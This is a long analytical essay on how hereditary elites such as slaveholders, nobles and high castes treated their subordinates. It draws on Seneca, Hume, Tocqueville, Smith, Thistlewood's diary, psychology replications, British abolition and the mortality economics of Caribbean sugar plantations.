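# How Hereditary Elites with Secure Status Treated Their Subordinates

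## Role reversal, secure elites and how treatment is measured

Hereditary elites inherit their rank from their parents and expect to pass it on to their children. Examples include the slaveholding families of the American South, the high castes of Indian villages and the landed nobles of Europe. Their subordinates were slaves, labourers of the lowest castes, and serfs (peasants legally bound to a lord or his land, who owed him labour or dues). Historians have long argued about how such elites treated these people, and why some masters worked their labourers to death while others fed theirs through a famine.

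An old explanation holds that people treat the weak fairly because they could one day be weak themselves. An elite whose members almost never lose their rank has little such reason to be fair. Any protection its subordinates had must have come mostly from sympathy, custom, religion, outside law, the master's own profit or the trouble that subordinates could cause him.

### The argument from role reversal

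Seneca, a first-century Roman senator and philosopher who owned slaves, gave the old role-reversal explanation in a letter to a friend. In the translation *On Master and Slave*, he recalls men of distinguished birth who were on their way to the Senate when the massacres of Marius's day brought them so low that one became a shepherd and another the caretaker of a cottage. He expects his reader to object that he has no master. In Canina Littera's *Live kindly with your servants* (2023), Seneca answers that he could still have one, and reminds him of Hecuba the queen of Troy, King Croesus, the mother of Darius, Plato and Diogenes. He therefore advises his reader to live with his inferiors as he would wish his superiors to live with him.

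Role reversal here means the prospect that members of the dominant group, or their descendants, will become subordinates. Its likelihood affects whether a purely selfish master should favour a general rule against harshness. Let *p* be the chance that he or his heirs end up as subordinates, *g* the gain from harshness while dominant, and *L* the loss from the same harshness while subordinate. He should favour the rule when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*g*. If the loss is ten times the gain, he should favour it once *p* exceeds one in eleven. If *p* is one in a thousand, the loss would have to be about a thousand times the gain.

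Even where *p* is high, the argument supports less than it seems to. It gives a master a reason to want a rule that will still hold after he has fallen. It gives him much less reason to be kind this afternoon, since his own gentleness does not bind whoever captures him. Seneca gets round this by asking his reader to imagine the fall, whatever its odds, and imagination of that sort might work on a master who is perfectly safe. (Tocqueville doubted that it would, where ranks are fixed.)

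The American philosopher John Rawls later made this uncertainty part of his "original position", in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Wolf (2023), in *Liberal Dependency Care Versus Subject-Centered Liberal Justice*, points out that Rawls took conditions for this choice from David Hume, and that these exclude anyone who cannot cooperate fully, such as people who need lifelong care. Hume had recognised this exclusion and stated it bluntly.

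### Hume's powerless creatures

In *Of Justice*, section 3 of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a rational species living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that its members could not resist us or make us feel the effects of their resentment, however much we provoked them. He thought the laws of humanity would oblige us to give these creatures "gentle usage", but that we would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice. They could have no property, because they would hold everything by our permission, and only our compassion and kindness would restrain us.

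Hume's conclusion is less harsh than it sounds, because by "justice" he meant mainly the rules that secure possessions, let people transfer them by consent and hold people to their promises. *Smith's Humean Criticism of Hume's Account of the Origin of Justice* (Pack and Schliesser, 2006) describes these rules as a convention by which people restrain their greed out of self-interest. Each person leaves the others' goods alone because he has learned that this keeps his own safer. Hume argued that the rules lapse when they stop being useful, and he supported this by changing the circumstances one at a time. Nobody bothers to own what nature supplies without limit, such as air. If everyone loved everyone else as himself, nobody would need a promise. After a shipwreck, people seize whatever will keep them alive, and an honest man who has fallen among ruffians picks up the nearest sword without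 asking whose it is. Extreme inequality is another such case, since the strong gain nothing from a rule that restrains them towards people who cannot harm them.

So the protection of subordinates depends on humanity. In *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Zagorac (2015) takes Hume to mean by this a disinterested preference for the well-being of others, prompted by sympathy. She finds it too weak to protect the vulnerable. People feel for strangers but act mostly for those close to them, and even then they may not act. Humane people also leave the inequality alone, and they attend to the interests of the weak only where their own are not at stake. Finally, the strong decide what is good for the weak, which the philosopher Michael Ridge calls paternalist. For slaves and serfs, the conflict of interests seems the most serious of these problems. Nearly everything a master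 might do for his workers affects his interest in their labour, so a kindness that gives way to that interest can do very little for them.

Hume was gloomier about actual masters than "gentle usage" suggests. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over the American Indians tempted them to imagine themselves in this position and led them to throw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". In *Of the Populousness of Ancient Nations* (1752), in a passage that the website Theories of Race reprints, he noted the "little humanity" commonly found in slaveholders accustomed from infancy to command others so completely. If compassion is the only check on masters, and growing up as a master wears it down, then the creatures have little protection where mastery is hereditary.

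It is unclear whether slaves and serfs count as Hume's creatures. Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, stresses that he made his creatures rational. They can obey, give things up, and resent their position, but they have no power to change it. She thinks he had women in mind, though a few lines later he observes that women are commonly able to break up the confederacy of men against them. She also rejects the inference that rules cannot cover those who did not make them, because children make no laws and still have rights. She reads Hume charitably, as meaning only that the weak cannot depend on rules that serve the strong. Vaccari (2023), in *Hume on Justice as a Virtue*, reports that her argument ends hopefully, with inferiors who are helpless individually joining forces to make their resentment felt, at least where their superiors cannot do without them.

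Vaccari contrasts this with Martha Nussbaum's objection that when equals invent rules for their own benefit, everyone else is left at their mercy. Some of those left out, such as animals and people with severe disabilities, may never be able to band together. Baier's reading seems to describe slaves and serfs better, since they could run away, work slowly, burn a barn or rise together. But it makes their protection depend on how well the master keeps them apart, so Nussbaum's objection still applies to those he succeeds in isolating. Resentment may even harm these people. Vaccari calls it "toxic" when the injured person cannot act on it, because the frustrated wish for redress adds to the pain of the injury.

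Pollock (2016) defends Hume against Ridge by arguing that the imagined creatures feel no unease at depending wholly on others, and so would not think themselves wronged. That may rescue the thought experiment, but it also means the experiment doesn't apply to history, because human slaves plainly did feel that unease.

Adam Smith had a more basic objection to this approach. Pack and Schliesser explain that he thought Hume gave too much weight to usefulness and too little to resentment. He argued that even unthinking people abhor fraud and injustice and enjoy seeing the culprit punished, though few of them have ever considered what society needs. If Smith was right, a wronged person with no power may still find a protector in a bystander who resents the wrong on his behalf. Only the historical record can show whether masters ever felt such resentment when other masters wronged their subordinates.

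### Three kinds of security

Hume's creatures are weak in every way, which makes their superiors safe in every way, but historical elites were safe in only some ways. Security of rank is the near-certainty that members of an elite and their heirs will stay in it. Security from revolt is the elite's safety, as a group, from overthrow or attack by its subordinates. Security of tenure is how long a particular master or lord can expect to keep the same land and people.

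The three come apart easily:

- A Virginia planter of 1850 had security of rank and, debts aside, of tenure, and a white majority stood between him and a successful revolt. (The children he fathered by an enslaved woman were slaves, but the law did not count them as his heirs.)
- A Spartan citizen had no prospect of becoming a helot, one of the serf-like people who farmed his land, yet the helots outnumbered the citizens and he lived in readiness for their revolt.
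- A Mughal revenue-holder, an officer to whom the emperor assigned the taxes of a district in place of a salary, ran little risk of becoming a peasant but could expect the emperor to move him within a few years.

If we know only that an elite was "secure", we can predict little about how it treated its subordinates, because the three kinds of security push in different directions. Security of rank removes the argument from role reversal. Security from revolt removes fear, and the effect of that is hard to predict, since a frightened elite may make concessions or may resort to terror. Seneca was familiar with this fear. In the translation at Roman Letters, he quotes a proverb that we have as many enemies as we have slaves, and replies that masters make them enemies by their own arrogance. Security of tenure should, if anything, help subordinates, because a master who expects to keep the same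 people for thirty years loses by ruining their health, while one with three years left does not.

### Protective norms and kindness that pays

A protective norm is a shared rule that limits what dominant people may do to their subordinates or requires them to give help. Much decent treatment needs no such rule, because self-interest can be reason enough, as when farmers feed their oxen. A planter who sent for the doctor when a field hand fell ill may have been protecting several years' income, and we cannot distinguish that motive from a sense of duty by looking at the doctor's bill.

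Self-interest and a norm of decent treatment can be told apart in cases where decency costs masters more than it returns. One test is whether masters went on feeding people who had grown too old to work. Another is whether they still avoided wearing workers out when the price of a new one fell. If treatment improved and worsened with that price, masters were acting from self-interest, whatever they believed about themselves. Their behaviour towards one another is also evidence, because a rule that neighbours enforce through gossip, refusal of credit or prosecution is a norm rather than one man's kindness. It also matters whether subordinates could appeal to the rule. A labourer who says "you owe us grain in a bad year", and whose lord feels obliged to answer, has a claim that the favourite servant in the big house lacks.

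None of this requires masters to be fond of their subordinates. Zagorac notes that Hume allowed humanity to become a duty in some relations, so that a father who lacks affection for his child still knows he must look after the child, and does so. If a norm survived the loss of role reversal, masters would likewise follow it even when they felt nothing. Where following the norm was always profitable too, the evidence cannot show which motive masters acted on, and it is better to leave the question open than to credit them with following the norm.

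### What there is to measure

Hume used population to judge the societies of Greece and Rome, starting with slavery, according to Econlib's *David Hume on Ancient Revolutions*. *David Hume and the Politics of Slavery* reports that he faulted Roman slavery for its bad effect on population growth. Modern historians still start with similar measures, namely mortality and whether a subject population replaced itself. But fevers kill people under kind masters too, and a workforce made up largely of newly imported young men will have few births however it is treated. A fair comparison therefore needs people of similar age and sex in a similar disease environment.

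Height is a subtler measure of treatment. An adult's height reflects what he ate while growing, minus the nutrition used up by work and illness. Clerks recorded heights for other purposes, in ships' manifests, muster rolls and advertisements for runaways. But the height of a man of twenty-five is evidence about his childhood, perhaps under another owner, rather than his current treatment. The records also leave out the children who fared worst, because they died before anyone measured them.

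Punishment records are an unreliable measure of treatment, although they look more direct. A plantation journal that records few whippings may reflect a lenient master, a careless diarist, or a place where one whipping had frightened everyone for a year.

Family separation, which historians trace through wills, bills of sale and estate inventories, comes closer to testing a norm, because a seller who kept a couple or a mother and child together often gave up money to do it. Grain, loans or remitted rent given when the harvest failed are useful evidence in the same way, but it matters who received them. Feeding a tenant who could easily be replaced is better evidence of a lord's sense of obligation than feeding a slave is of an owner's, since the owner is protecting his purchase, unless the tenant's grain was a loan that bound him more tightly.

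The last measure, access to courts, is the closest on the list to justice in Hume's sense, because a court lets a weak person make his resentment felt through someone else's power. Assessing it requires knowing whether subordinates could sue and testify, how often they won, and what their masters did to them afterward, since statutes alone are weak evidence.

An elite could do well on one of these measures and badly on another. An owner could feed a boy well enough to grow tall and then sell him away from his mother at twelve. Anyone who claims that one elite was "kinder" than another therefore has to specify in what respect.

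### Who kept the records, and the missing baseline

Masters, or people in their pay, wrote most of the surviving records. They kept accounts of what cost them money, so they were more likely to record a lost workday than an insult. Large, orderly estates left more records than small ones. When masters wrote for the public, they were often defending the institution they lived by, so their descriptions of contented dependants are less reliable, as with any interested witness. Admissions against their own interest are stronger evidence, such as the remark by Seneca, a slaveholder writing to a man of his own class, that "we" are arrogant and cruel to our slaves. His advice is evidence of how he thought masters ought to behave, and if anything it suggests that many did not behave that way.

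Seneca's letter also illustrates why there is less evidence from the subordinates' side. At the dinners he describes in Roman Letters, the slaves stand all night in silence and are beaten for a cough or a hiccup. He adds that people who may not speak in front of their master speak about him elsewhere. A master could hardly record those conversations in his diary. Historians recover pieces of them from petitions, court testimony, songs, and the memoirs and interviews of people who had got free. All of these sources have their own distortions, since some editors had a cause to promote, some speakers had reason to please their interviewers, and those who died before they could be interviewed are missing.

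The bias matters most for claims about change. The claim that protective norms decayed once an elite became secure implies that treatment was better before. Testing it requires an earlier measurement of the same thing, in a comparable population, from records of similar quality, and such measurements are scarce. Complaints can increase because more people can write, even if treatment hasn't worsened. A new law against cruelty may mean that cruelty had grown or that officials had begun to object to it, and old men may remember past lords as kinder than they were. A slave colony may never have had protective norms to lose, and high castes were often well established before the earliest usable village records. In those cases historians can still compare the treatment of one elite's subordinates with that of another's, or with that of free labourers in the same place and decade, but they have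 no starting point from which to measure a decline.

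## Sympathy across a fixed line of rank

Hume expected compassion to restrain the strong where justice did not. Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, thought inherited rank weakened compassion as well. He argued this in a chapter of *Democracy in America* on why manners soften as people become more equal.

In *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville argues that a person feels for someone else by imagining himself in that person's place, which he can do at a glance only if they think and feel in much the same way. Where birth fixes everyone's position, each class has its own opinions, customs and rights, and its members "scarcely believe that they belong to the same human race" as others. They therefore cannot judge another class's pain by their own. Because members of a class think of themselves as one family, they feel more sympathy for one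 another than citizens of a democracy do, but they do not extend it to other classes.

Nobles did sometimes risk their lives for the people on their land. Tocqueville attributed this to duty and honour rather than sympathy. In his view, a noble owed protection to his own vassals but could feel nothing for peasants in general. He noted that medieval chroniclers grieve at length over a dead noble but mention the massacre of common people only briefly. On this account, a norm of protection can hold without sympathy, but it helps only people tied to a lord who owes them protection.

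Seneca had asked safe masters to imagine their own fall. If Tocqueville was right, a man born to his rank would find that hard, because he could barely imagine being one of the people below him. In this argument, the obstacle to sympathy is the difference between ranks rather than the master's security. Tocqueville thought peasants, who had little security, were just as unfeeling towards nobles once the feudal tie broke, and he cited the atrocities they committed. By this reasoning, a secure elite that shared its subordinates' language, church and daily habits should have felt more for them than an insecure elite that shared none of these. This is hard to test, because hereditary elites usually took care to dress, speak and marry differently from the people below them.

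### Brittany and the American South

In 1675 the common people of Brittany revolted against a new tax, and the authorities punished them savagely. Madame de Sévigné, a noblewoman staying on her estate there, described the punishments in letters to her daughter, which Tocqueville quotes. She wrote that the authorities had driven out the residents of a whole street in Rennes and forbidden anyone, on pain of death, to take them in, so that old men, children and women who had just given birth wandered out of the town in tears. They had also broken a fiddler on the wheel for starting the looting of the stamped paper, and hung his quarters at the four corners of the town. She remarked that Brittany set the other provinces a fine example, above all by teaching them to respect their governors and not throw stones into their gardens. Then she turned to a friend's visit and the enchanting weather.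 In another letter she joked that only one man a week was now being broken on the wheel, and that a hanging seemed a refreshment.

Tocqueville insisted that Madame de Sévigné was neither selfish nor cruel. She loved her children, felt for her friends and treated her own servants and vassals kindly. But in his view she had "no clear notion of suffering in anyone who was not a person of quality".

The letters don't quite bear this out. She noticed that the old men and the new mothers were crying. If her sympathy failed, it was because she noticed their distress and still saw no reason to stop joking. She may also have been careful about what she wrote, since she was friendly with the governor's wife and other people might open her letters. Either way, she is one witness, and Tocqueville picked her because she suited his argument.

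Tocqueville's American case is a better test because it compares how the same people treated two groups. He found white Americans unusually compassionate. They had almost removed the death penalty from their laws, and he believed they had executed nobody for a political offence in fifty years. Yet a man full of humanity towards his equals felt little for his slaves, who endured what Tocqueville called horrid sufferings and barbarous punishments. He concluded that American mildness came from equality and had little to do with civilization or education.

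The comparison rules out the idea that slaveholders were simply hard people. It is much weaker evidence that inequality caused their lack of compassion for slaves, since masters and slaves also differed in race, and the masters lived off the slaves' work. Tocqueville wrote that masters saw slavery both as profitable and as an evil that did not affect them. He also conceded that the physical condition of slaves was perhaps less severe in the United States than in any other European colony in the New World. If American masters had so little compassion, something else must have made their slaves' physical condition less severe.

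### Living at close quarters

Masters had daily contact with their slaves, but this need not have broken down the unlikeness that Tocqueville described. In the next chapter he observed that where birth alone decides rank, people of different ranks talk to each other easily, because neither hopes to rise nor fears to sink. The same reasoning suggests that a planter could be intimate with slaves without endangering his rank. He could let a slave nurse his children, shave his throat and sleep outside his bedroom door, and nobody would take the slave for his equal.

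Adam Smith thought that some kinds of closeness did make masters more sympathetic. According to AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Slavery* (2019), he believed that masters who worked beside their slaves in the same conditions had been generous to them and often thought of them as faithful friends. As societies grew richer, the daily lives of masters and slaves became more different, until masters could no longer imagine what slaves endured. The closeness Smith described came from shared work and conditions, which living in the same house did not guarantee, since a maid who slept on the floor of her mistress's room still lived a completely different life.

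Smith also saw an obstacle to sympathy besides distance. To sympathise with someone who has been wronged is to share his resentment of whoever wronged him, so a master who sympathised fully with his slave would have to resent himself. Few people can stand this, and Smith thought they would rather stir up their old hatreds and persist in injustice "merely because we once were unjust". If Smith was right, contact could make things worse by giving the master more to avoid thinking about.

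Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, described something similar in his *Narrative* (1845). His mistress in Baltimore, Sophia Auld, had worked as a weaver and had never had a slave before him. At first she treated him as she would any child and began to teach him the alphabet. Her husband told her to stop because he said reading would make the boy unfit to be a slave. Douglass wrote that she then opposed his reading even more violently than her husband did, and would rush at him if she caught him with a newspaper. Hume had blamed masters' hardness on their being used to command from infancy, but Auld became hard as an adult, within a few years. Douglass was writing for the abolitionist cause, and a portrait of a kind woman ruined by slavery suited it well. But making her cruel from the start would have suited it equally well, so his account of her early kindness is fairly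 credible.

Some masters kept even their own children as slaves. A Virginian law of 1662 gave a child the status of its mother, and the other slave colonies did the same, so a planter who had a child with an enslaved woman became the owner of his son or daughter. Some fathers freed these children. The census of 1860 classed about a tenth of American slaves as "mulatto", against more than a third of free Black people, which suggests that white ancestry improved a slave's chance of freedom. The difference overstates the effect, because free people also passed their freedom on to their children. But the same census counted some 400,000 people of mixed ancestry who were still slaves. Douglass, whose own father was reputedly his master, thought that masters' children suffered more than other slaves, because their presence offended the master's wife and the master often sold them to please her.

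The fullest record of a slaveholder's daily life is the diary of Thomas Thistlewood, an Englishman who worked as an overseer in western Jamaica from 1750, later bought his own slaves and land, and died there in 1786. He lived among enslaved people and often saw few whites. He knew the slaves by name and recorded their illnesses, quarrels and love affairs, along with what he did to them. He flogged them and had salt, lime juice and pepper rubbed into the wounds. When he caught a man named Derby eating sugar cane, he had him flogged in this way and then ordered another slave to defecate in Derby's mouth. The historian Trevor Burnard, in *Mastery, Tyranny, and Desire* (2004), counted 3,852 sexual acts with 138 women in the diary. Nearly all of the women were enslaved and in no position to refuse him.

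Thistlewood could sympathize with a slave, but he felt this for only one woman and went on flogging other slaves. She was Phibbah, an enslaved housekeeper who belonged to another family and was his partner for more than thirty years. When he changed employers in 1757 and her owners would not let her go with him, he wrote that he pitied her and that she was "in miserable slavery", so he could see what slavery was like for a slave. He later obtained their son's freedom, and his will provided for hers.

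Inherited rank does not explain all of this. Thistlewood was a farmer's son who arrived in Jamaica at twenty-nine with very little. He was not secure from revolt either, since slaves outnumbered whites on the island by about ten to one, and some of his cruelty was probably meant to terrify them. We also can't be sure how typical he was, because few other overseers kept such a diary. But his neighbours did not shun him, and he became a magistrate in 1775. If white Jamaicans had a norm protecting slaves, he evidently had not broken it badly enough to lose his standing.

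### Experiments on power and class

Thistlewood and Auld both seem to have hardened after they acquired power over others. Psychologists have studied whether power alone hardens people. If it does so quickly, every elite would have trouble sympathising with the people below it, whatever its beliefs.

The best-known experiments are in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), by Adam Galinsky, Joe Magee, Ena Inesi and Deborah Gruenfeld. Participants wrote about a time when they had power over someone or when someone had power over them. In one study they then drew a capital E on their foreheads. About a third of those who had recalled having power drew it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with about one in eight of the others.

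In another of the studies, 42 undergraduates read about a colleague who has a bad meal at a restaurant and emails the friend who recommended it, saying that it was "marvelous, just marvelous". Participants knew the message was sarcastic, but the friend in the story couldn't tell. They rated how sincere the friend would think it was. Those who had recalled having power gave an average rating of 3.74, compared with 4.84 for those who had recalled lacking it, so the first group was worse at setting aside what the friend didn't know. The difference was 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for psychology.

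A larger study did not reproduce the restaurant result. Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 2,969 people as part of Many Labs 3, a project that ran the same experiments at many sites. The two groups averaged 3.75 and 3.80, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.10). People who wrote longer essays about power, and so perhaps took the exercise more seriously, did not show a larger effect. In August 2026 FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, still listed this as the only attempt to repeat the 2006 work, though the atlas may have missed some. The forehead study needs its own large replication, but the restaurant result is no longer sound evidence about powerful people.

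Research on social class followed a similar pattern. Piff, Kraus, Côté and colleagues (2010), in *Having less, giving more*, argued that lower-class people are more generous because they have to rely on others, and reported four studies that supported this. In one, participants divided points between themselves and a stranger, and lower-class participants gave more away. In another, they were more willing to give up time to help a lab partner who had arrived late. Each study had between 81 and 155 participants.

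Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015), in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*, checked the claim against large representative surveys from Germany, the United States and other countries. They mostly found the opposite. Higher-class people were more likely to give to charity (in samples of up to 32,090) and to volunteer (up to 37,136), and they reported helping others more in everyday situations (3,902). They were not less generous in any analysis. The researchers also explained a statistic popular with journalists, that poor American households gave 4.3 per cent of their income to charity and the richest gave 2.1 per cent. It covers only households that gave something, and poor households are less likely to give at all. When households that gave nothing are included, the share of income given tends to rise with class.

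Direct replications failed too. Stamos and colleagues (2020) ran two preregistered studies. For the first, which repeated the points game with Californian students, FORRT's *Having less, giving more* records no significant correlation between class and giving. Later field studies by Piff's group had found that people of higher status behaved less ethically. *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* reports two similar repeats of those studies, neither of which found the effect.

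The most complete meta-analysis so far, led by researchers at the Institute of Psychology, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025), combines 471 studies and 2.34 million people. In it, people of higher class were slightly more prosocial, meaning more inclined to help, give and cooperate. The correlation is 0.065, so class accounts for less than half of one per cent of the variation between people. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* that the link was weaker when people acted in private, so some of the extra generosity may be for show.

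A reanalysis of these data, *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior* (Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke, 2026), comes closer to the situation of a master and his slaves. It uses only the 245 studies that measured actual behaviour and an objective indicator of class, and separates them by whether the helper dealt directly with the person in need. The correlation between class and helping was 0.10 when he did not, as in donating to charity, and 0.03 when he did. Stark and colleagues think two influences cancel out: richer people can better afford to help, while poorer people feel more connected to whoever is in front of them. Under this theory, the rich could be less helpful face to face when helping costs no money, but the correlation in such cases was 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

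These failures don't show that slaveholders felt sympathy for the people they enslaved. A student who spends a few minutes recalling a time when he was in charge returns to his ordinary life when the session ends. He did not grow up among people who told him that others were made to serve him, and he loses no income by caring about them. The restaurant task also measures whether people remember what someone else doesn't know, which is different from feeling another person's pain. The rich and poor people in the class surveys have the same legal rights, and their positions can change. Experiments that make power stable or unstable, and experiments with members of real castes, come closer to inherited rank. If a ten-minute exercise had reliably made people less sensitive to others, it would have been reasonable to suppose that a lifetime of mastery did so more thoroughly. Without that result,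 explanations of how masters hardened have to rest on their upbringing, beliefs, fears and profits, which only historical evidence can show.

### Whose sympathy ended British slavery

Some slaveholders freed their slaves on principle, among them many Quakers and, after the American Revolution, a number of Virginians. But the largest peaceful emancipation before the American Civil War was won by campaigners who mostly owned no slaves. In 1787 a small committee in London, most of them Quakers, began a campaign against the slave trade. By 1792 Parliament had received 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures. Parliament banned the trade in 1807. In 1833, after petitions with well over a million signatures, it passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire. The West Indian planters and their allies in Parliament fought the campaign almost to the end.

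The campaigners used Tocqueville's mechanism long before he described it. The potter Josiah Wedgwood produced a medallion of a kneeling African in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?", an appeal to the viewer to see a likeness. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, published an autobiography in 1789 that let readers see his life from his point of view. These appeals worked on people who were no more likely to become slaves than a Jamaican planter was, so the prospect of role reversal cannot explain their support. Their support is some evidence for Smith's view that a bystander will resent a wrong on the victim's behalf.

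Tocqueville's own theory fits this badly. In the chapter on softening manners, he contrasted mild, equal America with aristocratic England, whose criminal law still kept "the bloody traces of the dark ages". But when he published it in 1840, England had abolished slavery in its colonies and America still allowed it. Smith's point about self-resentment explains the difference better. A Manchester weaver who signed an antislavery petition could condemn slaveholders while implicating himself and his employer at most through the sugar he ate and the cheap cotton his employer bought.

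Several leading campaigners had once been much closer to slavery. John Newton had captained slave ships, and Zachary Macaulay had worked on a Jamaican plantation in his youth. They supplied firsthand details that people in London could not. But they spoke out after they had left, Newton more than thirty years after his last slaving voyage. Smith, too, found slavery much easier to condemn from a distance. AdamSmithWorks points out that he fiercely condemned the enslavement of Africans in print, although there were probably fewer than a hundred African slaves in Scotland. He was much gentler about the Scottish colliers, whom the law bound to their mines for life. In his lectures he stressed that their masters had to pay them and could not kill them, and he left their bondage out of his published books. Many of his students came from well-off Scottish families who were used to how the mines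 worked.

In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it about 1.8 per cent of national income a year for sixty years, including lost commerce, dearer sugar and naval patrols, and that some 5,000 Britons died in it. These losses are hard to reconcile with the historian Eric Williams's 1944 argument that Britain gave up slavery once it was no longer profitable. But Kaufmann and Pape attributed the sacrifice less to sympathy for Africans than to Protestant Dissenters' wish to cleanse their own country of sin, and to the influence of Dissenters' votes when the parties in Parliament were closely matched. A great slave revolt in Jamaica in the winter of 1831–32 also helped persuade Parliament that slavery could not last.

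How Parliament divided the costs suggests how far the sympathy went. It paid the owners £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of a year's government spending. This came to roughly £25 for each of the 800,000 or so people freed, but less than £1 for each inhabitant of the United Kingdom. Tocqueville had said that people in democratic ages gladly relieve the suffering of others "when they can do so without much hurting themselves", and spreading the cost over a whole nation made that possible. The former slaves received no money, and the act required most of them to keep working unpaid for their old masters for most of the week, as "apprentices". Further protests in Britain and unrest in the colonies ended the arrangement early, in 1838.

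## Owners' interest in keeping subordinates alive and productive

A master lost money when a slave died, even if he felt nothing for his slaves. Inherited rank may have strengthened his interest in keeping them alive, because a man who expected his grandchildren to own the estate also had an interest in its future workers. How much this protected the workers depended on the price of replacing them and how long the master expected to keep them.

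### When it pays to work people to death

Suppose, with invented figures, that each worker on a plantation earns his owner £10 a year and that 3 in every 100 die each year. If the owner drives them harder, each earns £12 and 7 in every 100 die. For every 100 workers, the owner takes in an extra £200 a year but has to replace 4 more workers, so driving them harder is profitable if a new worker costs less than £50. At a price of £30 the owner gains 16 shillings a year per worker, and at £70 he loses 16 shillings.

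However, planters bid for slaves according to what they could get out of them, so slaves cost most where the land was richest, where driving them also yielded most. If driving added £6 instead of £2, it was profitable as long as a slave cost less than £150.

Some planters seem to have compared the cost of keeping slaves alive with the cost of replacing them. Discovering Bristol's *The plantation economy* states that it was generally cheaper to work slaves to death and import new ones than to look after those already there, and that plantation life was especially brutal before the 1760s. John Newton, the slave captain turned abolitionist, wrote in 1788 about a conversation he had with a planter in Antigua in 1751. The planter told him that his neighbours had calculated that wearing slaves out and buying more cost less than giving them moderate work and good food, and that on several estates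 a slave seldom lived more than nine years. Newton was recalling this conversation decades later, so the nine-year figure may not be exact.

Planters' attitude to births is better evidence, because it appears in more sources. Morgan (2006), in *Slave Women and Reproduction in Jamaica, c.1776–1834*, writes that before 1807 British Caribbean owners compared the cost of buying Africans with the cost of rearing children, and regarded buying as necessary. A child had to be fed for years before doing much work, and might well die first. Sheridan (1985), in *Doctors and slaves*, quotes a Jamaican doctor who said that tetanus often killed half the infants born in a year.

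James Ramsay, a clergyman on St Kitts, wrote in 1784 that some managers were openly pleased when a woman miscarried, because she would have no child to excuse her from work. James Tobin, a sugar merchant and former planter, called Ramsay's charges gross misrepresentations and said that new mothers always had a month's rest. But a millwright with fifteen years in Jamaica told Parliament that he had often heard overseers on absentees' estates say they would rather the children died. All three witnesses were taking part in a campaign, on one side or the other, but they agreed that the workforce was not replacing itself. Tobin used this to argue that the estates could not do without new slaves from Africa.

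Richard Dunn's *A Tale of Two Plantations* reports that more than 800,000 Africans were sold to Jamaican planters between 1655 and 1807. Yet the island had only about 355,000 slaves in 1807.

### The sugar colonies before and after 1807

If replacement cost matters, treatment should have improved as slaves became more expensive. In *Slave Prices, the African Slave Trade, and Productivity in the Caribbean* (2005), David Eltis, Frank Lewis and David Richardson found that the price of newly landed Africans more than doubled over the eighteenth century. Mortality fell over the same period. Sheridan (1983) estimated that without imports, Jamaica's slave population would have shrunk by about 3.5 per cent a year until 1750, 2.7 per cent over the next twenty-five years and 2.0 per cent over the last twenty-five years of the century. He credited part of the improvement to better food, clothing, housing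 and medical care, and part to the growing proportions of women and of slaves born on the island.

After Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, planters could legally buy slaves only from other owners, and the British Caribbean islands as a whole could replace their workers only through births. In a letter that Sheridan quotes, Samuel Jeffries, one of Lord Penrhyn's agents in Jamaica, wrote that planters must now learn "to be satisfied with less produce and make the Negroes more easy". He recommended giving women lighter work so that they would raise more children. His successor paid two dollars to each mother who brought him a month-old baby, and two more to the midwife.

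A few owners had thought of this earlier. Philip Gibbes, the absentee owner of an estate in Barbados, gave every mother half a day off a month for each child, up to half a day a week for four children. He also suggested giving the children small hoes and other farm tools to play with.

The registers that owners had to keep from about 1817 show that deaths among Jamaica's slaves exceeded births by only 0.7 per thousand a year in 1817–20, down from the earlier 20 per thousand. Much of this fall would have happened even if planters had changed nothing, because new arrivals died fastest, about one in three of them within three years. If each year's newcomers had made up 4 per cent of the island's slaves, their extra deaths would account for about half of the earlier decrease.

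The figures then worsened, and by 1829–32 deaths among Jamaican slaves exceeded births by 4.8 per thousand. Higman (1986), in *Population and Labor in the British Caribbean in the Early Nineteenth Century*, estimates that the slave population of the whole British Caribbean fell from 775,000 in 1807 to 665,000 in 1834.

Historians disagree about what these numbers mean. *The amelioration of British West Indian slavery* (Ward, 2018) explains that until about 1970 most historians thought owners had considerably improved the slaves' maintenance from the later eighteenth century. Later research disputed this. Some historians hold that conditions in Jamaica worsened in the 1820s because sugar prices were falling and owners expected to lose their slaves soon.

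Ward (2022), in *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*, tested that view by separating Africans from people born in Jamaica. He found that deaths exceeded births mainly because the last Africans were growing old and nobody was replacing them. The Jamaican-born were reproducing themselves by the late 1820s, and far more of their infants and young children survived. These children would do little work for years, so he infers that owners were investing for the long term and that emancipation took them by surprise. Higman had found estates and parishes where the island-born population did not grow, but his findings are compatible with Ward's average for the island.

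Planters who could no longer buy workers seem to have taken better care of babies and their mothers. In the British Caribbean, about half of slave women in the mid-eighteenth century had no children, and Morgan reports that as many as a third still had none at emancipation. In the United States, about 10 per cent of slave women never had a child. It is much less clear that adults in the cane fields gained anything, since Ward notes that there is little direct evidence about workloads, diet or punishment.

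Joseph Foster Barham II, who owned the well-recorded Mesopotamia estate in western Jamaica, found the slave trade so appalling that he stopped buying Africans in 1792 and later voted for abolition in Parliament. He kept producing sugar, and his managers put more women into the field gangs. According to Brasenose College's *Research Sketch*, the risk of death was 55 to 75 per cent higher for women who arrived after 1792 than for those who came earlier. Forster and Smith, in *Surviving slavery*, found no such increase for men. They estimate that continuous gang work shortened survival by about 30 per cent compared with no gang work.

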